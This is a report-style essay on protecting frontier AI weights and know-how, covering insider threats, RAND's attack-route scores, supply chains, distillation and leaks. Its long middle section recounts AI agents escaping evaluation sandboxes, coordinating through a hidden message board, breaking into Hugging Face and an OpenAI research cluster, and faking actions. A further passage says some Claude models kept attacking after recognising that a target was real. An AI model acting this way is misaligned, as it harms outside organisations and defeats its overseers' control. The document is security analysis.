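AI companies have begun to recruit people with counterintelligence experience. Constantin, summarising an investigation by the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that a former FBI agent became its global head of corporate security in August 2025. OpenAI has also divided its offices into areas with different access rules. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies to look for threats among its own employees, and says it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

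Vetting during hiring can catch a false identity or an undisclosed employer, but not an intention that forms later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he started copying documents, at about the time a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. A lab worried about such cases has to keep monitoring people after it hires them, and monitoring does sometimes work. OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, and its cameras provided much of the evidence that prosecutors have described.

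Monitoring and restricted access also slow research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders facing intense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Engineers who can see one another's code can reuse it and spot mistakes, which is harder when a company divides its work into closed compartments. Close surveillance may also damage trust. Skilled researchers can find work elsewhere, and a lab that treats them all as suspects may drive some away or create the kind of resentment that its monitoring is meant to detect.

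Suspicion could also fall unfairly on particular groups. All three of the accused engineers are foreign nationals, but three cases are far too few to justify treating nationality as a warning sign. The FBI investigated at least two of the cases, and its counterintelligence investigators look for foreign connections, so thefts without one may be less likely to become public. A lab that excluded people by nationality would lose many honest researchers and would not stop a citizen who wanted money or had a grievance.

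The conflict with whistleblowing is harder to resolve. The people who described OpenAI's internal security to Reuters asked for or received anonymity. Software that flags unusual searches, downloads or outside contacts could expose such people as easily as it exposes thieves. Staff who expect this may stop reporting weak security, and the lab would then lose one of its better sources of information about its weaknesses.

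Outside oversight can only partly solve this problem. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs report their defences against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a public account could help a malicious employee get around them. A regulator could then check whether the monitoring was effective and whether it was excessive, but the staff being monitored would not see the report.

Weights are easier than know-how to protect without intruding on staff. A lab can record every attempt to copy a checkpoint without reading anyone's messages, and few whistleblowers would need to take a model to prove their point. Protecting know-how as thoroughly would require the lab to watch which documents people read and whom they talk to.

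## The case that data centres, suppliers and know-how matter more

The argument against focusing on research clusters is that the greater risks lie elsewhere. A lab could track every checkpoint and vet every researcher, and still lose a model to a state that had tampered with its equipment. It could also keep the weights safe but lose its lead if a rival learned its methods or trained another model on the outputs of the lab's model. The evidence comes mainly from RAND's work on attackers and know-how, and from recent accusations that Chinese companies have copied American models.

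### Attackers and their routes

For its 2024 report, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation using each of the 38 attack vectors. It turned their answers into scores from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). For each class of attacker, the table gives the highest score in each category of vectors.

| Category of route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
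|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access-control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
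| Recruiting, coercing or planting people | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

By RAND's scores, an amateur has no route to stealing model weights with a better than 60 percent chance of success. A lone professional has two such routes, crime syndicates and insiders have 13, leading cyber-capable institutions have 18, and the most capable states at full effort have 29. Of those 29, 13 involve physical access, suppliers or people, and better security in research clusters would close few of those 13.

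Physical routes separate states from other attackers most clearly. Four of the seven physical routes score 1 for every attacker class below OC4. Getting past a building's access controls, for example, scores 1 for crime syndicates and insiders, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

The scores assume an ordinary technology company with security at about SL1, and Thiergart estimates that most frontier labs do better. An attack also counts as a success even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. The experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers, and less about physical, supply-chain and human routes than about ordinary hacking. The case for putting hardware and buildings first therefore relies on the scores the experts agreed on least. But RAND warned that the scores may be too low, since capable states probably have methods that outside experts do not know about.

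### Hardware and suppliers

A data centre contains processors, network cards and storage devices from many manufacturers, and much of this equipment runs its own software. A lab's permissions and approvals control which people and programs may read the weights, but they offer little protection if someone has altered the equipment that handles the weights during approved use.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered attacks through software suppliers feasible for nearly every class of attacker, not only states, because AI developers depend heavily on open-source code that anyone can try to tamper with. Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence that few of them could achieve.

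Research clusters also run in data centres, on much the same equipment as production systems, so a state that compromised the hardware might well take the weights from a research cluster. Such a theft would be consistent with the view that weights are most exposed on research systems, but it would also show that controls on researchers' accounts, code and copies were not enough to protect the weights.

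Specialists give hardware protection a high priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. Confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected part of the hardware while a program uses it, came fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither hardware measure was among the six that participants considered most cost-effective. A list of shared security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by standards for testing defences.

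These rankings reflect what experts want the field to work on and do not estimate how often thieves will use each route. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several recommendations, but does not list the hardware measures among them.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. They found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's SL3, while others had made no public commitment. They expect some improvements to be fairly quick but think securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. Companies may also need help from governments,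 which hold classified threat information that labs cannot see.

### Copies in production

Releasing a model creates more copies of its weights. Each running copy of the model needs a full set of weights in memory, and the lab adds copies as demand grows. If it ran 500 copies across ten data centres, it would have to protect 500 sets of weights at ten sites. Labs often rent these data centres from cloud companies, whose staff and suppliers they do not vet themselves.

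More sites give more chances to an attacker who works through buildings or equipment. The number of copies matters less to someone attacking the software, because the machines run nearly the same programs. A single flaw could expose every copy, and fixing it could protect them all. Delaney and colleagues judge that a public model is probably at least as easy to steal as an internal one. This fits the argument, but it does not concern the relative importance of hardware.

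Labs could build much safer production sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects some of them with links that carry data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proof to check the most important components. According to the paper, proven technology would be enough to build one now. The design is inflexible, because the software has to stay fixed, few people can enter, and connections to the outside are limited. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilots, not for general use. A lab that followed this advice could protect a pilot better than the same model's commercial release.

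### Know-how

Rivals may not need a particular set of weights if they can learn how to produce their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. Some of these insights concern a model's architecture and initial training, while others improve a trained model or make it run more efficiently.

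The savings from better methods are large. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, methods that are *t* months newer reduce the computing power needed by a factor of:

2^(*t*/8)

A rival two years behind in its methods would need eight times as much computing power to match a lab's results, and stealing the methods would remove that disadvantage for every later model the rival trained. A thief would usually gain less than this, because researchers publish many advances and rivals discover others independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may do so for years.

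They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to respond better using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before it was published could have used it to improve every large language model they trained afterwards.

The 20 experts in the study worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal too much in casual conversations or conference talks. They thought even amateurs could exploit several routes, such as exposed credentials and former employees. A valuable idea may also be very short, so a lab cannot assume its most important secrets will be the hardest to steal.

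Protecting know-how also depends partly on securing research systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list experimental systems among the places where know-how is found, along with code, documents, messages and people's memories. An intruder on a research cluster might find details of a training method even if they couldn't reach the weights.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report based on two anonymous sources. Stricter control of checkpoints would not have protected the forum. OpenAI has not publicly identified the stolen details, so outsiders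 cannot judge how useful they would have been to a rival.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities, though not its weights, without breaking into the lab's private systems. Distillation, or training one model to imitate another, requires only the stronger model's answers to many questions. Labs distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts may not have stood out individually.

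In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

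The public evidence does not establish how much these companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek copied from American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

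DeepSeek is also a disputed example for the argument about know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its V3 and R1 models as evidence that better methods can make up for a shortage of hardware. The American agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. If they are right, some of the apparent saving came from other companies' models.

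Labs can stop some of this copying by identifying suspicious accounts, but they have less control over answers that their customers pass on. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations with a model as a harder problem than direct attacks. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

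Better security on research clusters would not prevent distillation, because rivals collect the model's answers through the service that the lab sells. But distillation only works on models that a rival can query, so a rival that wants an unreleased model still has to steal it or get someone with access to query it. Labs therefore still need to protect their research systems.

### The public record

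Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no theft of a leading lab's closed weights appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how secure the weights are.

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice. If it does notice, it may keep quiet. OpenAI's executives told employees about the forum intrusion in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). OpenAI had still not disclosed the breach publicly when the New York Times reported it in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

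States have good reason to keep their thefts secret, since a lab that knew about one would investigate and close the route. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also reported that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

A short calculation shows why the type of thief matters. If each theft has a probability *d* of becoming public, independently of the others, the probability of hearing about none of *k* thefts is:

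(1 − *d*)^*k*

The lack of public cases is fair evidence that amateurs have not been stealing and publishing leading labs' closed models, but very weak evidence about states. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a state's theft has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and a theft by someone who posts the files online has a 90 percent chance. Three state thefts would all stay hidden 73 percent of the time, while a single theft by someone who posts the files would stay hidden only 10 percent of the time. The difference is realistic, since NovelAI's stolen model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks.

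The evidence does not support the case that hardware and buildings matter more either, since nobody has publicly documented a theft of a leading lab's weights through altered equipment or a break-in at a data centre. RAND points to serious breaches at American intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme. These show that capable attackers can defeat expensive defences, but they don't show which route attackers would choose against an AI lab.

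### The cheapest sufficient route

People who consider research systems the weakest point can reply that attackers take the easiest route that works. A state able to tamper with processors does not need to if a researcher has left a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. RAND's scores partly support this reply. Exploiting additional, less secure copies scores 5 for both OC4 and OC5, while defeating the physical security of hardware scores 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5.

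The reply applies well to amateurs and lone professionals, who have little chance of succeeding through most physical and supply-chain routes. It also applies to many criminal groups, which have limited money and can choose another target, although they may be able to afford attacks through software suppliers. An insider's easiest route is usually the access that comes with the job.

The route a leading state agency would take at its normal level of effort depends on the lab. Such an agency has many targets, so it would probably start with stray copies of the weights and exposed credentials. If the lab has removed those, the agency may turn to suppliers or people. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, which suggests that easier routes were still open to such an agency.

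The reply is weakest when applied to the most capable states working at full effort. They have the money and staff to try several routes at once. They also reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so an attack that would be very expensive to develop from scratch may cost them little extra. They may prefer a more expensive route if the lab is less likely to notice it.

The order in which attackers try routes is a good reason to secure research systems first. But if supply chains and buildings take years to secure, a lab that wants protection from the most capable states has to start on them while its research clusters still have weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

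## What the OpenAI breach of July 2026 shows about evaluation sandboxes

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's own models escaped their evaluation sandboxes while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. They had not been instructed to do any of this. It is the best-documented breach of an AI lab's research systems, and OpenAI and outside investigators have both published long accounts that show how the isolation failed.

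### The intended isolation

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, every agent worked in its own container, an isolated software environment with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI controlled the network separately, so an agent that took over its container would still face another barrier.

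The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a service that stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the test allowed network access only for installing packages this way. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but Artifactory could, so an agent that managed to misuse it could reach the internet indirectly. Many research workloads also shared the same Artifactory credential, which let agents on unrelated tasks read and write files in the same place.

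OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. It had built monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it used these monitors on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on this test.

### Warnings from May to early July

The agents first misused Artifactory during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet needed files from links it could not open, so it tried to break into Artifactory to reach them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. Others soon found such notes and added their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents could do this without exploiting a security flaw because the shared credential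 allowed them to write files.

By May 26, agents had used information from the message board to help them find a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

On June 26, agents taking the hacking test gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised that the test could continue.

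The agents kept their access for another week, until they generated so much activity that Artifactory went down late on July 4. OpenAI uncovered the full compromise only when this outage prompted an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which reported on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it had found. A rebuilt service was running by July 6, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.

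Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, described these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. Staff did notice most of them, but the information did not reach the right people. The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Those leaders treated the compromise as a fault in one service and repaired that service.

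Stopping the test on June 27 might not have been enough either. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, and agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart. To prevent what followed, somebody would have had to recognise that the agents were looking for any way out and cut Artifactory's own internet connection.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents regained internet access early on July 8 by misusing Artifactory in ways the repairs had not blocked. They also set up a new message board that did not depend on the credential OpenAI had removed.

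Some agents that were stuck on their tasks inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On July 10, one of them found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and it shared them on the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain credentials for its production systems, where they began running their own commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

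By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for its cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

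Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The later timeline suggests that this gave the team too much credit. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on July 19, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems. Investigators connected the two events on July 20.

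### The takeover of a research cluster

On July 19, agents broke out of Artifactory onto the machine that ran it. From there they gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported the virtual computers OpenAI used as sandboxes.

In a separate test that day, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. They could use it to issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time. Nobody had removed this material, so the agents did not need to repeat the earlier break-in.

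The times in OpenAI's technical report show how slowly people responded compared with the agents:

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity linked to Artifactory's credentials |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine in the cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on Artifactory |
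| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |

Responders began to stop the test more than five and a half hours after the alert. The agents had already read the secrets by then, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Carlucci and colleagues had questioned whether even a 30-minute delay is short enough for AI agents.

The 956 secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Agents also used stolen credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. A network boundary protects less when an intruder can obtain the permissions needed to change it.

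### The outside review

OpenAI invited two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files during six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

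An estimated 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and an estimated 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares do not show which model is more likely to attack, because they also depend on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

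OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded in their review that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

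OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the takeover of the research cluster. The two sides also agreed to leave the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards out of the review.

The investigators had too much material to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators warned that the agents made errors and may have described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the attacking agents had faked, although every fake the investigators found was a small test.

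The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore approximate. The exclusion of July 19 is a bigger problem for judging the risk to weights, because the public has only OpenAI's own account of the events that came closest to its sensitive systems. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings of that account.

### Whether the agents could have taken weights

OpenAI's technical report records no theft of weights. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but that statement does not mention weights. The report also does not specify whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to the storage that holds the weights. The agents also obtained credentials linked to the service that manages permissions in OpenAI's cloud, and it is unclear how much access those credentials gave.

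The weights may well have been out of reach, because the cluster supported sandboxes, which don't need weights. OpenAI's 2024 rule also required several people to approve access to the weights. If that rule covered every route into the storage, administrator control of a sandbox cluster would not have been enough to reach them. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the rule covered every route.

The technical report gives sizes for two of the private files that the agents took, and both are small. One was a 16-megabyte archive of test material, which an agent encrypted and split into five parts before uploading it to a public dataset. The other was 731 megabytes. A 2-terabyte checkpoint is about 2,700 times the size of the larger file, and would still be nearly 700 times its size if compressed to 4 bits per weight.

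The agents also brought the 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's environment from outside, so its transfer is weak evidence about whether they could have sent terabytes out. Monitoring for large transfers could miss a file of that size, because it would fit within RAND's example allowance of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher. A good deal of source code or a list of passwords would fit too.

The fact that the agents took no weights is weak evidence that the weights were safe, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no use for weights. A human intruder with the same access would have searched for different things and might have tried to avoid notice, whereas the agents generated enough traffic to bring down a shared service. OpenAI has since moved the internal model's checkpoints to restricted storage.

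### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Staff found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

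The tests of Claude ran in environments supplied by the security-testing company Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had live internet access, although Claude had been told that they did not. Claude therefore did not have to defeat any isolation to get out.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

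Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another organisation's systems during a hacking test, again with Irregular as the partner. Meta said the model had internet access because of a configuration mistake by Irregular, and that it was still investigating (Shepparton News, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular called the event a basic configuration error and not a sandbox escape (Channelwise).

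For the safety of weights, the most important difference between these cases is where the tests ran. Anthropic says that its tests used dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so a model that escaped had no path through that infrastructure to Anthropic's research. OpenAI's agents started inside its research environment and reached a cluster and its secrets. Separating tests as Anthropic describes can protect a lab's weights even when the sandbox fails, but it does not protect outsiders whose systems a model attacks.

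### The sandbox or the model

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. McKerchar (2026) argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the OpenAI breach was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Much of the timeline supports this, because a human intruder would also have been helped by a shared credential, a service with its own route to the internet, key material that anyone could read, and an alert that did not stop the test.

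Anthropic similarly interpreted its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's training to act as its developers intend. That is plausible, since the models had false information about their surroundings, but a developer has an interest in blaming the test environment instead of its product. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it was attacking was real and continued.

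*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly ordinary. It argues that the models' behaviour was the real weakness and that they would have probed any environment. The agent that attacked Artifactory over a spreadsheet in May is good evidence for this, because nobody had asked it to hack anything. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the infrastructure increased during one of the training runs that produced the internal model. Some of those attempts had earned the model a reward, so training reinforced them.

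The behaviour still depended on circumstances. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents read the board and declined to take part. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

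That result supports the view that research systems are more exposed than production ones, at least to attacks by the models themselves. But customer safeguards might not have prevented the breach. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, from 700 to 7, that could still have been enough, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. However, it had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

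The events provide a rough test of both explanations. OpenAI repaired the known flaws in early July, but the agents soon found other ways out, so fixing individual flaws in a sandbox was not enough. Better behaviour was not enough either, since Anthropic's most recent model behaved better than the older ones but had already broken into a company's application by the time it stopped.

A lab that wants to protect its weights has good reason to work on containment before model training, because containment also protects against human intruders. Training a model to respect limits does not stop someone who has stolen a researcher's account. But the models' behaviour determines how often the containment is tested. Security staff can sometimes accept a series of small weaknesses because few attackers would have the patience to find and combine them all. That assumption is much less safe when a lab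 runs tens of thousands of persistent agents, some of them on tasks they cannot solve.

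## What contractor and early-access systems have lost

Anthropic's and Meta's hacking tests went wrong in environments that an outside company had set up. AI labs share their models with many partners, including testing companies, contractors that help with training and customers who try models before release. Some of these partners receive a copy of the weights, but many can only send the model questions and read its answers. In two well-known cases, a developer gave partners the weights, and the weights became public. In a third, Anthropic's partner could only query the model, and outsiders gained use of the model but not its weights.

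### Two leaks of weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Nobody has publicly established who did it, but any approved researcher could have passed the files on.

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, its weights took up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a large memory stick. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them for this to contain the leak. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

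The second leak became public in late January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's openly released Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

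The leaked version was compressed and, according to Mensch, watermarked. A watermark may help a developer trace a copy to a customer, but it can't undo the leak. Users found the compressed model impressive, which supports RAND's advice to assume that a 4-bit version of a model is worth stealing. Miqu had about 70 billion parameters, so a 4-bit copy would take up about 35 gigabytes instead of 140.

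Meta and Mistral had each given up control of a copy of their weights, so nobody needed to break into their research systems. After that, the secrecy of the weights depended on every recipient. As in the earlier calculation about insiders, each person at a partner who can copy the files adds to the chance that somebody will. A lab usually knows less about those people than about its own staff.

However, neither developer was guarding its most valuable secret. Meta wanted many researchers to use LLaMA, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the leaked model quite openly. A partner holding the weights of a leading unreleased model would probably face much stricter conditions, so the two leaks do not show how often such a partner would let them leak.

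### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from general release because Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions about 40 other organisations.

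A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen, and the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group located Mythos using that person's credentials and details from a data breach at the training company Mercor. The Mercor data reportedly described Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess the model's web address (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, 2026).

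The contractor's credentials probably mattered more than the guessed address, although some coverage explains the access by the guess alone. A correct address should not be enough to use a restricted model. It is unclear whether the contractor was supposed to have access to Mythos. If not, Anthropic or its vendor broke the principle of least privilege, under which an account for evaluating one model would not also give access to another.

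Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the company works with a small number of outside companies that help with model development. Anthropic had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

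VKTR reported that by late April the company had still not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access. The company does not appear to have published any findings since. It nonetheless widened access to the model in June, adding 150 organisations in 15 countries for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

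All of these reports describe people using Mythos, and none describes anyone copying its weights. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models, but that claim is also about access, not copying weights.

The group could in principle have used Mythos's answers to train an imitation, but probably not a good one. If five people had each sent 200 questions a day for the two weeks before Bloomberg's report, they would have collected 14,000 answers, less than a thousandth of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese developers it accused of distillation.

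A lab can withdraw access only if it notices the misuse. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report", which suggests the company may have learned of the group from journalists. The group had reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention. Monitoring for dangerous requests could therefore have missed the group, but a check on who was using the contractor's account might have caught it.

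David Lindner, a security chief interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the early-access companies could probably use Mythos. That worry is reasonable, but the group got in through a contractor, not one of those companies. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the forum's success.

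Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". The criticism fits the contractor's account. But Anthropic let the contractor query the model without handing over its weights, and that architectural choice seems to have worked.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March 2026 Mercor lost a large amount of data through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect their applications to AI services.

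Attackers calling themselves TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. With these they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from any system that installed them. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). But developers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, an average of about 90,000 downloads every 40 minutes. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

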